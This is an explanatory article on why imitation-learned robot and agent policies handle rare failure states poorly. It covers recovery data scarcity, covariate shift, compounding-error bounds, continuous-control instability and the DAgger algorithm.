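# Why learned policies recover poorly from rare failure states

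## What a recovery state is and why training data contains so few

Many robots, self-driving cars and language-model agents (programs in which a language model works through a task with tools such as a browser or a command line) use a trained model to choose each step. These models tend to perform well while a task goes to plan and much worse after something has gone wrong. A robot arm that reliably puts cups on a shelf may occasionally close its gripper beside the cup, move the empty gripper to the shelf, and open it there as usual. This happens largely because the training data contains thousands of examples of carrying a cup but very few of going back for one.

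### Policies and two ways of training them

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its next action. For the arm with the cup, the state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the joints and the cup are and whether the gripper holds the cup. The robot observes only camera images and joint readings, which can leave out the important part of the state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, use a similar cup task to point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. At each step the policy outputs a small movement, which leads to a new state. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its number of steps is the horizon, T. At ten actions a second, a twenty-second task has T = 200.

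An expert demonstration is a recording of the task done well. Usually a person steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer stores the state and the action at every step, though a scripted controller or an older policy can also play the expert, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes. Behavior cloning treats these recordings as ordinary supervised learning. Given M recorded pairs of a state s and an expert action a, it looks for the policy π that makes the average error as small as possible:

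$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(a_j,\pi(s_j)\big)$$

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, for instance as a squared distance. Every pair counts equally in this average, whether it shows a routine reach or the one moment when the cup slipped.

Reinforcement learning does not need recorded actions. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome of each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over the T steps. Developers often train a policy on demonstrations first and then refine it by trial and error, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Reinforcement learning also has a shortage of failure states, for somewhat different reasons.

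### Off-nominal states and recovery

Nominal states occur when the task goes as planned, as when the open gripper nears the cup or the closed gripper lifts it. Off-nominal states occur after an error or a fault, such as a gripper closed on air or a cup lying on its side. A cup that starts a little further left than usual is ordinary variation. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot failures, defines a state as a failure if the robot's preceding action caused it, the goal is still unmet, and continuing with the current plan would not meet it. It also requires that some other sequence of actions could still reach the goal.

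The benchmark sorts failures by how much the robot must put right. In the cup example, the mildest failure is a miss that leaves the cup in place, so the arm only needs to try again. If the cup has shifted, the arm must reach for it differently. If the cup has toppled, the arm must stand it upright before continuing. In the hardest cases, the failure has moved another object, such as a jug that now blocks the shelf. Across four groups of tasks, none of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested recovered from more than 12.4% of the hardest failures, while the best recovery rate for simple retries was 56.9%.

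Recovery means returning from an off-nominal state to one from which the agent can finish the task or safely stop. Stopping safely matters when the task can no longer be finished, such as when the cup has shattered. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a fallback in which a human operator takes over by remote control. If the operator fails too, the robot stands still, the operator knows about it, and someone can retry or replan. Robot benchmarks often don't give credit for safe stops. Liu and colleagues, for example, count only completion of the original task, so an arm that stopped safely would score the same as one that kept grasping at nothing.

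Engineers can also write recovery into a plan by hand as a contingency branch, which the agent carries out only if a stated failure occurs, for example "if the gripper is closed and empty, open it, rise and look again". In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot reaching for a door handle runs preset steps when it detects an anomaly. It may wait four to five seconds in case an obstruction clears, or move back to a starting position from which the policy is known to work. When the experimenters introduced anomalies, the policy alone succeeded in none of 20 trials; with detection and the preset steps, it succeeded in 75%. A cloned policy has no such explicit branches, so whatever it does after a missed grasp comes from generalizing over its demonstrations.

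### Own errors and outside faults

A cup can end up on its side because the policy closed the gripper too early or because somebody bumped the table, and the camera image may be identical in both cases. Closing the gripper too early is the policy's own error. The bump is an outside fault, a category that also includes failed tools and other drivers' actions.

Industrial robotics researchers sometimes draw the boundary elsewhere. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) separates external disturbances, such as an operator knocking the robot, from process-related failures, which include a slipping grasp. For training, it is more useful to classify a state by whether the policy's choice of action caused it. By that test, a wet cup sliding out of a sound grip is an outside fault. Some cases remain mixed, since a firmer grip might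 have held the cup.

Which remedy can work depends on whether a failure comes from the policy's own errors or from an outside fault. A policy's own errors are specific to it, and retraining changes them. The direct way to find them is to run that policy and record the states it reaches, which yields on-policy data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *RaC* that failures staged by people may not resemble the errors a learned policy makes. The rate of outside faults depends largely on the surroundings. A tool failure that occurs once in a million calls will be missing from any practical number of practice runs, however carefully an expert labels them, unless somebody causes it deliberately. *RePO-VLA* (2026) does something like this in simulation by forcing the gripper open during a lift.

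Some evidence suggests that policies are especially poor at recovering from their own errors. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took failed simulated runs, marked where a lasting deviation had set in, replayed the recorded actions up to that point and then handed control to the policy under test. On RoboTwin, one of their two simulated platforms, policies recovered in only 15.24% to 19.82% of the scenarios drawn from their own failed runs, while other policies recovered in 58.06% to 70.27% on the same groups of scenarios. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the annotators discarded any deviation that the original policy had gone on to repair. Still, the other policies' results show that many of these states were recoverable.

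### Covariate shift and two ways of scoring a policy

A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs while that policy is acting. The expert and the trained policy have different state distributions. Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it encounters when it acts. Osa and colleagues treat the demonstrations as the source distribution and the learner's own runs as the target.

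A policy usually drifts away from the demonstrated states in small steps. For example, it might reach a centimeter too far to the right because of camera noise, leaving the gripper in a position that no demonstration contains. Training put almost no constraint on what the policy does there, so its next action is likelier to be wrong and to take it even further from the demonstrations. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of T, the number of steps in the task. *Rewind-IL* (2026) describes how the policy often keeps producing actions that are consistent with one another while the task makes no progress.

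Low error on held-out demonstrations, those kept back from training, is weak evidence of how well a policy will act, because these demonstrations also come from the expert and so sample the expert's states. Scoring a policy on them is open-loop evaluation, in which a program compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones without executing them. If the policy gets step 49 badly wrong, its input at step 50 is still the recorded state, with the gripper where the expert had it. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, and its actions determine the states it faces next.

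In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several types of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket, scored 82 saved models on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 runs on the real robot. The type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest pose. No demonstration could have exposed this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The recordings even slightly favored holding still, because they opened with a short idle stretch in which that was the correct action. After Cowling cut those idle frames from the training data, matched models went from 2 successes in 40 runs to 34 in 70.

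The rest pose is a nominal state, so this is a failure that open-loop scoring misses more than a failure to recover. Held-out error is still useful. Within each type of policy, it fell as the number of demonstrations rose and success improved, and for one type it predicted success well among the runs in which the arm started. The ranking across types is less certain, since Cowling scored them over different numbers of future steps, and the study covers only one task on one arm.

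Closed-loop tests can also fail to measure recovery if every run begins from a normal starting position. On LIBERO, another simulated platform, Li and colleagues found a policy that finished 98.83% of tasks from normal starts but 48.00% from off-nominal states. Another policy finished fewer tasks from normal starts (94.17%) but more from off-nominal states (64.40%), which shows that the ranking of two policies can reverse. The benchmark leaves out the easiest and hardest recoveries, so these percentages do not estimate how well a robot would recover from an average mishap.

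### Counting the recovery examples

Recovery steps can make up a tiny share of the training data. Suppose a team records 10,000 demonstrations of the cup task, each 200 steps long, for a total of 2 million state-action pairs. If the demonstrator drops the cup in 1 of every 1,000 demonstrations and needs 5 steps to get it back, 10 demonstrations contain a recovery. Together they supply 50 pairs, or 0.0025% of the data.

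A policy that got all 50 recovery pairs wrong and everything else right would still match the expert on 99.9975% of the training steps. If training draws random batches of 256 pairs, a recovery pair appears about once every 156 batches. The 50 pairs are also less varied than 50 independent examples would be, because they come from only ten drops and consecutive steps of one drop look much alike.

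Suppose the trained policy drops or misses the cup in 5% of its runs and spends the last 100 of the 200 steps in each of those runs failing to recover. Off-nominal states then make up 2.5% of the states it encounters, a thousand times their share of the training data.

The share of demonstrations that contain a recovery varies between datasets. Team AgiBot-World (2025), in *AgiBot World Colosseo*, kept the trajectories in which its skilled teleoperators dropped something and recovered, and labeled each with the cause and time of the error. These made up about 1% of roughly a million trajectories. Hu and colleagues checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery, which they define narrowly as a return to an earlier familiar state, in 3.68% of episodes. They found a correction, which continues from the mishap without first going back, in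 16.58%. These rates are well above 1 in 1,000, but they count whole episodes and combine every kind of mishap. The share of steps that show how to retrieve a particular object from a particular predicament is far smaller, and for many predicaments it is zero. In the robot tests reported in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), one recurring cause of failure was that a missed grasp or a dropped object created a recovery problem that the demonstrations did not contain.

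Skilled demonstrators make the shortage worse. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices move more slowly than experts, make more errors, and give less stable demonstrations, with misgrasps and stalls. Projects therefore train their operators or hire good ones, but as operators improve, they record fewer recoveries. A policy trained on an expert's clean data still makes more errors than the expert. Using clumsy demonstrations is not a simple fix, because behavior cloning also copies their hesitation and overshooting.

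Curation then removes some of what is left. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that teams frequently discard failed and near-failed trajectories or label them only coarsely. *RoboMIND* (2024) filtered out its failures during quality inspection and released 5,000 of them separately, including one in which the gripper opens unexpectedly and drops a carrot. Such recordings help train failure detectors, but a recording that stops at the drop contains the off-nominal state without any action leading out of it for behavior cloning to imitate.

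Recording more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change the proportion of recoveries. With 100,000 cup demonstrations instead of 10,000, the team would have 500 recovery pairs among 20 million, which is still 0.0025%. A flexible enough model may learn something from 500 pairs that it could not learn from 50. But each additional recovery takes another 1,000 demonstrations, whereas an operator who dropped the cup on purpose could record one every time. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier system that hung shirts on hangers with about 75% success after more than 5,000 demonstrations, and they attribute the plateau to data biased toward clean successes. That figure alone cannot separate the effect of the bias from the difficulty of handling cloth, though we would expect a plateau when recoveries are so rare in the data.

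## How copying errors grow over a task

A longer task gives a policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect. Both effects harm a cloned policy with few recovery examples as the horizon T grows, and theorists have worked out how fast the damage can increase. That growth depends on whether the error rate is measured on the expert's states or the policy's own, whether an expert could still rescue the task after a mistake, and whether actions are discrete or continuous.

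### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 0 while the task is on track and 1 while it is not. J(π) is the expected total cost when policy π acts for all T steps, so it lies between 0 and T. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A developer can estimate this number from held-out demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

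$$J(\pi)\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The T²ε bound can be proved from the chance of making at least one mistake. Suppose the expert performs the task while we record the action the policy would take at each step. The probabilities of disagreement at the T steps average ε, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the whole run is at most their sum, Tε. If the two never disagree, the policy would have produced the same run as the expert, with the same loss. If they do disagree, the policy's run may differ from that point on, but its total loss can't exceed T. The policy's expected loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε more than the expert's.

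This argument assumes that the policy never recovers. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculate the loss slightly more precisely under the same assumption. If the policy errs with probability ε at every step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. With ε = 0.001, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected loss, from 4.9 steps to 18.8.

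The cup-placing policy described earlier drops or misses the cup in 5% of its 200-step runs, even though its ε is very small. If one wrong action causes each failure, the policy makes one such error every 20 runs, or 4,000 steps, so ε is 0.00025. The bound then allows an average of up to 10 lost steps per run. The actual average is 5, because 5% of the runs lose their last 100 steps. A run can't lose more than T steps, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/T. For a 200-step task, 1/T is 0.005, so a policy that matches the expert on 99.5% of held-out steps can have no guarantee.

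Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which errors grow at nearly this rate. A model predicts a sequence one output at a time. During training it always receives the correct previous output, and it errs with probability ε. At test time it receives its own previous output instead, and the expected number of mistakes over T outputs can reach

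$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

One way to derive this formula is to assume there are only two possible outputs and each depends on the one before. After a mistake, the model applies the right rule to the wrong symbol, so its outputs stay wrong until a second mistake flips them back. The probability that output t is wrong is then (1−(1−2ε)^t)/2, and summing this from t = 1 to T gives the formula.

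For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, (0.998)^101 is about 0.817. The middle term is therefore 0.183/0.004, or about 45.8, and the total is 50 − 45.8 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes. If errors did not compound, the total would be Tε = 0.1 mistakes. The general bound of T²ε gives 10. Over very long sequences the growth levels off, because the model's error rate reaches about one half and can't go higher.

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which the cost of a policy with error rate ε contains the full T²ε term, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly on that task after a single demonstration. The example shows how much harm a given error rate can do, but not that cloning will end up with that error rate, and much of the later dispute is about this difference.

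### The price of one mistake

Now let ε describe the policy's error on the states that the policy itself reaches. The growth with T can then be linear, provided that single mistakes are cheap to repair. Recoverability, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon$$

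The proof hands control from the policy to the expert at different moments. Write π₁:ₜ for a run in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the policy does. The difference between these two extremes is a sum of small changes:

$$J(\pi)-J(\text{expert})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]$$

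Each bracket compares two runs. The policy controls both before step t, so they have the same distribution of states up to that step. At step t the policy acts in one run and the expert in the other, and from step t+1 the expert acts in both. Their costs can differ only if the policy and the expert choose different actions at step t, and then by at most u. So each bracket is at most u times the chance of an error at step t, and the sum is at most uTε.

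If a demonstrator needs 10 extra steps to pick up a dropped cup, u is about 10. With T = 200 and an error rate of 0.001 on the states the policy itself visits, the policy loses at most 2 steps per run on average. Ross and colleagues note that u stays constant as T grows if, after a mistake, the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would otherwise have been in. If performance is measured by counting disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

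But if the cup shatters, even the expert can't recover, and every remaining step is lost, so u approaches T and uTε approaches T²ε. Because u is a maximum over every action in every state the policy reaches, one irreversible action can raise it. Suppose 99 of every 100 mistakes lose two steps each and the hundredth breaks the cup at the start of a 200-step task. Then u is 200, although the average mistake loses about 4 steps. The proof would also work with the average loss, which is often more informative, but to calculate it a team would need to know which mistakes the policy actually makes.

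A small u means that the expert could recover, not that the policy can. The policy's ability to recover affects the bound through ε, which can be very different on the expert's states and on the policy's own. The cup policy errs on 0.025% of the expert's steps, but if it does the wrong thing throughout its failed recoveries, it errs on 2.5% of its own. With u = 10, the linear bound uTε is then 50, which is weaker than the bound of 10 that T²ε gives using the error on the expert's states. The linear bound becomes useful only after training has lowered the error on the policy's own states. DAgger is designed to do this by having an expert label those states.

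Both bounds also apply to an average over runs, which can hide failures after a rare outside fault. Suppose a gripper motor fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, whether the policy or the expert is in control. If the policy loses all 200 steps after each such fault, its average rises by only 0.02 lost steps per run. The policy can therefore nearly match the expert's average even if it never recovers from a motor failure.

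### When more demonstrations are enough

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, but in practice ε depends on how many demonstrations a team records. Under the older analysis, n demonstrations reduce ε to roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. (For neural networks, a measure of the network's complexity replaces log|Π|.) The bound then becomes roughly T² log|Π|/n, which suggests that a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the bound the same.

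Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic. They consider cloning with the log loss, which charges the policy the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers train language models with the same loss. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and with probability at least 1−δ, the cloned policy falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

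$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here R is the largest total reward that one run can earn. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the task. If only final success counts, R is 1 and the shortfall does not depend on the length.

The improvement comes from counting runs that contain any mistake, rather than counting mistaken steps as the older analysis did. The policy's run and the expert's run look the same until the first disagreement, so the chance that the policy makes at least one mistake while acting equals the chance that it would have made at least one on the expert's run. Covariate shift therefore doesn't affect the comparison. With n demonstrations, the chance of a mistake in a run falls to about log|Π|/n, with no factor of T, and each run with a mistake loses at most R relative to the expert.

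Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 200. If the errors are scattered independently, about 18% of runs contain at least one. If they are clustered, 0.1% of runs could be wrong at every step and the rest perfect. The extra factor came from mixing these two cases. In the older argument, the per-step error rate could be as high as log|Π|/n, which happens only when mistakes cluster in a few runs, but the effect of those mistakes was calculated as if they were scattered over many.

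Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times T/n on it, even if the learner may question the expert while acting. So interaction with the expert cannot improve the dependence on T for policy classes in general, even when mistakes are easy to repair. These results rest on several assumptions:

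- The policy class contains the expert, so some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert's behavior exactly.
- The policy shares its parameters across steps. A network that uses the same weights at step 5 and step 150 satisfies this.
- The expert is deterministic. If it acts at random, the error can shrink with the square root of n instead of with n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again when every step counts.
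- Training comes close to minimizing the log loss. Leftover optimization error adds to the shortfall, though without an extra factor of T.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. A person steering a robot arm may react to the sound of a cup slipping, which a policy with only camera images can't do. Suppose the best available policy still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, however much data it gets. Foster and colleagues find that the T²ε penalty then returns for cloning that minimizes the number of errors, if every step counts toward the score. Log loss keeps its advantage if some available policy comes close to the expert by a stricter measure, taken over whole runs.

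Their experiments satisfy the first assumption by design, since the cloned network always has the same architecture as the expert. They varied T from 50 to 500 in the Atari game Beamrider and in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure with continuous joint movements. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not grow with T. The gap to the expert was largely independent of T in both environments, though it shrank slightly as T grew in Beamrider, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more data.

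Performance got worse as T rose in two other tasks. The decline was slight in a small driving game where a collision ends all progress, and clear in a language task where a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts becoming more complicated in longer tasks, and a rough measure based on the sizes of the network's weights did grow with T, especially for the brackets. This explanation fits their theory, but it also means that the effects of a task's length and difficulty can be hard to separate.

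They also construct a two-step task in which expert feedback helps. The expert's first action is complicated and random, but a poor first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes needs only a handful of episodes, whereas a standard offline learner must master the complicated first action and needs far more. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it shows that interaction can help by letting the learner make a simple recovery instead of imitating a difficult action.

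### Why a quadratic lower bound still holds

Rajaraman and colleagues had proved the seemingly opposite result that, for tasks with |S| states, T steps and N demonstrations, every learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times |S|T²/N on some task. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask it what to do during N practice runs. Behavior cloning reaches the same rate, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

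In one constructed task, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. Most states are rare, each occurring with probability 1/(N+1) at a given step, where N is the number of demonstrations. The chance that all N demonstrations miss a particular rare state at a particular step is about 37%, and a learner that later reaches that state at that step can only guess. Querying the expert during practice runs does not help, because any departure from the expert's action leads straight to the dead end, where there is nothing more to learn. The most informative thing the learner can do is follow the expert, which produces the same data as ordinary demonstrations.

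The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a completely different rule at every step. Knowing the right action in a state at step 5 then doesn't help the learner in the same state at step 6, so it has to learn T separate rules. This makes log|Π| T times larger in the formula from Foster and colleagues, and the linear dependence on T becomes quadratic again. If the same rule applied at every step, observing the expert's action in a state once would be enough for the whole run.

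The table below gives the upper bounds that Foster and colleagues derive for deterministic experts when every step can earn reward. It omits constants and minor logarithmic factors. Here k is the logarithm of the number of policies available at a single step.

| | Cloning from n demonstrations | Expert questioned during n runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | Tk/n | uTk/n |
| Separate parameters for each step | T²k/n | uTk/n |

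Interaction has a clear advantage only in the bottom row, and only if u is well below T. In the dead-end task, u is about T, which is why querying the expert didn't help there. Modern robot policies and language models share their parameters across steps, so the top row describes them better, as long as they can represent the expert.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid the quadratic rate without further help from the expert if it knows how actions change the state, for example through an accurate simulator. It can then work out how to correct itself in states the demonstrations never covered. Their method copies the expert wherever the expert's action is known. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that how often it visits each state and takes each action matches a second set of demonstrations. The shortfall then grows with T to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Exact optimization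 may be slow for long tasks, but an approximate solution still gives a guarantee.

### Exponential growth in continuous control

The analysis so far treats each action as either matching the expert's or not. A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as joint velocities, and a learned policy will almost never reproduce one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a smooth function learned from n exact samples. The typical error can be as small as 1/n, but the predictions still differ from the true values at practically every point. If every difference counts as a mismatch, ε is 1 and the T²ε bound gives no useful limit. A useful theory has to measure how far each action is from the expert's and how that distance changes over time.

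Copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, T, even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this stability both for the system on its own and for the system under the expert's control, and they assume that the expert is smooth and deterministic. They show that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has an error in action at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The result does not depend on the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without further practice.

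The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the constants in their construction, the first system has a deviation x and a second quantity y that change as follows when no one acts:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+0.3\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=-0.3\,x_t+0.6\,y_t$$

On its own, x would grow by 20% per step, but the whole system settles because a positive x pushes y down and a negative y pulls x back. In the second system, x becomes −0.95x + 0.3y and y becomes 0.6y, and this system also settles.

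In both systems the expert adds −0.3y to cancel the influence of y on x, and separately corrects any deviation in x. The demonstrations of the expert handling y always have x = 0, so they show it cancelling y but never correcting x. A policy that copies them removes the influence of y that was keeping the first system stable, and the demonstrations don't determine how it responds to x. If it adds kx, each step multiplies x by 1.2 + k in the first system and by k − 0.95 in the second. Setting k = −1.2 removes the deviation in one step in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. The best compromise is k = −0.125, but the deviation still grows by 7.5% per step in either system. At that rate, an initial error of 0.001 reaches 1 after 96 steps.

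If the policy did nothing, both systems would settle, but the policy would no longer be imitating the expert. The instability therefore comes from the policy's own reactions. In simulations of such a system, as an ordinary cloned policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its error in actual runs rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tested.

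A policy can avoid this error growth by giving up smoothness, by using memory or the current time step, or by randomizing in a way that depends on the state. In the two-system example, it could alternate between k = −1.2 and k = 0.95. In either system, one of these removes the deviation completely, and the other increases it by a limited amount for one step. A policy with memory could work out which system it faces from how x responded to its last action. A policy could also choose between the two corrections at random. The chance that any deviation remains then halves at every step, but the deviation keeps growing in the unlucky runs, which leaves a small risk of a very large error. A deterministic policy could switch abruptly between corrections depending on the size of x, which a smooth policy can't do.

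Some methods that robot engineers already use resemble these tricks. In the same simulations, Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, outperformed ordinary cloning. Action chunking, which executes several predicted actions in a row without a new observation, helped further. Broader demonstrations can also keep errors from growing exponentially, even with a smooth cloned policy. If the expert's states are spread in every direction, for instance because someone added noise to the actions, the data shows how to correct x.

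If the system is unstable without control, broad demonstrations still work, but a more sophisticated type of policy may not. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that without broad demonstrations, the error can grow as 2^T, again up to a ceiling, for every policy and every method that learns only from the expert's recordings. The state must have enough dimensions for the proof to hold, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also derives a worst case of 2^T for ordinary behavioral cloning.

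These are worst cases, and the Walker2d experiments show that continuous control does not always lead to them. Still, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that amplification is common in practice. The study tracked the effects of action errors in policies that predict several actions at a time. Errors clearly died out from few states, and growth was common among states where the rate of spread could be determined. The rate varied widely from state to state. It was also higher over short windows than over long ones, because a disturbance grows quickly at first and then levels off. A single growth factor per step therefore describes a real task poorly, but the initial growth alone may be enough to make a robot lose its grip on a cup.

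### When cloning suffices

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divide imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert visits the states the policy will reach. They assume unlimited data to isolate the effect of compounding errors.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, so more data can drive ε, and with it T²ε, towards zero. Cloning is enough here, and it makes sense to collect more demonstrations and use a sufficiently flexible model. Spencer and colleagues found that the standard simulated benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 expert runs, cloned policies scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on the running task HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487. The weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged walker, at 3,353 against 4,186, with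 wide variation. When Spencer and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, better optimization and different model classes often solved the problem. Foster and colleagues' flat results on Walker2d also come from this regime, so they are weak evidence about robots whose policies can't fully represent a human demonstrator.

In the hard regime, the policy class does not include the expert's policy, and the learned policy reaches some states that the expert never visits. Some error is then unavoidable, and the demonstrations don't show how to act afterwards. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the loss can grow as T²ε unless the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches.

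Many real failures have been traced to policies that take their own previous action as an input. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. Suppose a 200-step drive contains a single stretch of braking. A policy that always repeats the previous action errs only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is 99% accurate on the recording. If that policy controlled the car, it would never start braking, or if it braked once by mistake, it would never stop. Adding the previous action to a policy's inputs can therefore lower the held-out error while making the driving worse.

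De Haan and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 as a policy misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree. They argue that the policies in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would learn to watch the traffic light if it had enough varied data and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made severe because the remaining errors are concentrated where the policy's action affects its next input. They accept that no amount of data would fix the problem if the policy couldn't observe the causes of the expert's actions.

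Spencer and colleagues call the middle regime "Goldilocks" and suspect that it is common in practice. The policy class still lacks the expert, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The policy's error rate on its own states is then at most C times its error rate on the expert's, and putting Cε into the linear bound gives

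$$J(\pi)\le J(\text{expert})+\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$$

For ordinary cloning, the linear term helps only if Cu is smaller than T. In the cup example, off-nominal states were a thousand times as common in the policy's runs as in its training data, so C is at least 1,000. With T = 200, the quadratic term is smaller even if u is only 1, so the few recoveries in the demonstrations don't improve the guarantee.

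Those recoveries can still be useful if a simulator is available. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in simulation to see which states it reaches, then giving more weight in training to the demonstrated states that it visits more often than the expert did. If the estimated weights are accurate, the loss grows only linearly with T, and the expert doesn't have to provide any more labels. This solves the problem with unlimited data, but in the cup dataset nearly all of the extra weight would fall on 50 recovery steps from ten dropped cups. The policy's recovery behavior would then depend on how well those ten cases represented its own mistakes.

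## Labeling the states the learner reaches

Giving more weight to old demonstrations helps only with mistakes that an expert happened to make and correct while recording. The other option is to let the learned policy make its own mistakes and have an expert label the resulting states with the right actions. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011, and many later methods of collecting on-policy data are variants of it.

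### How DAgger works

DAgger proceeds in rounds. In round i:

1. The agent performs the task one or more times. At each step it takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the current policy's action otherwise.
2. The expert labels every state the agent reached with the action the expert would take there. This label becomes the training target even if the agent did something else.
3. The developer adds the new state-action pairs to those from all earlier rounds.
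4. Supervised learning on the whole collection produces the next policy, just as in behavior cloning.

After N rounds, the developer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best one, which may not be the last.

Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, so that round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Some mixing is useful early on, because a policy trained on little data makes many mistakes and visits states that a better policy would never reach. But even with β = 0.01 and T = 200, the expert acts at least once in 87% of runs, and one timely action may prevent a failure. The average of β over the rounds therefore has to approach zero.

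The cup-placing policy from the earlier examples fails in 5% of its runs and spends 100 steps in each failure, so 1,000 runs contain 5,000 off-nominal states for the expert to label. By comparison, 1,000 expert demonstrations would contain about five recovery steps. The 5,000 states come from only 50 failures, and many consecutive states look alike, but the failures are ones this policy actually produces.

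### What the guarantee promises

The proof assigns the policy from each round a loss equal to its average error on the states it reaches. Regret is the gap between the average of these losses over all rounds and the average loss of the single policy that, in hindsight, would have done best on all those states. A no-regret method makes this gap shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as some parabola.

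Let ε_N be the error of the best single policy in hindsight. If the regret is close to zero, the policies' average loss is close to ε_N or below it, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. Since that policy's loss comes from its own states, covariate shift no longer matters. Substituting ε_N into the linear bound for a policy's error on its own states gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

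where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T. Ross and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT if each round contains unlimited runs. With a fixed number of runs per round, their proof needs a number of rounds proportional to u²T², which is 4 million for u = 10 and T = 200. They expect a finer analysis to need far fewer, and their own experiments used 20.

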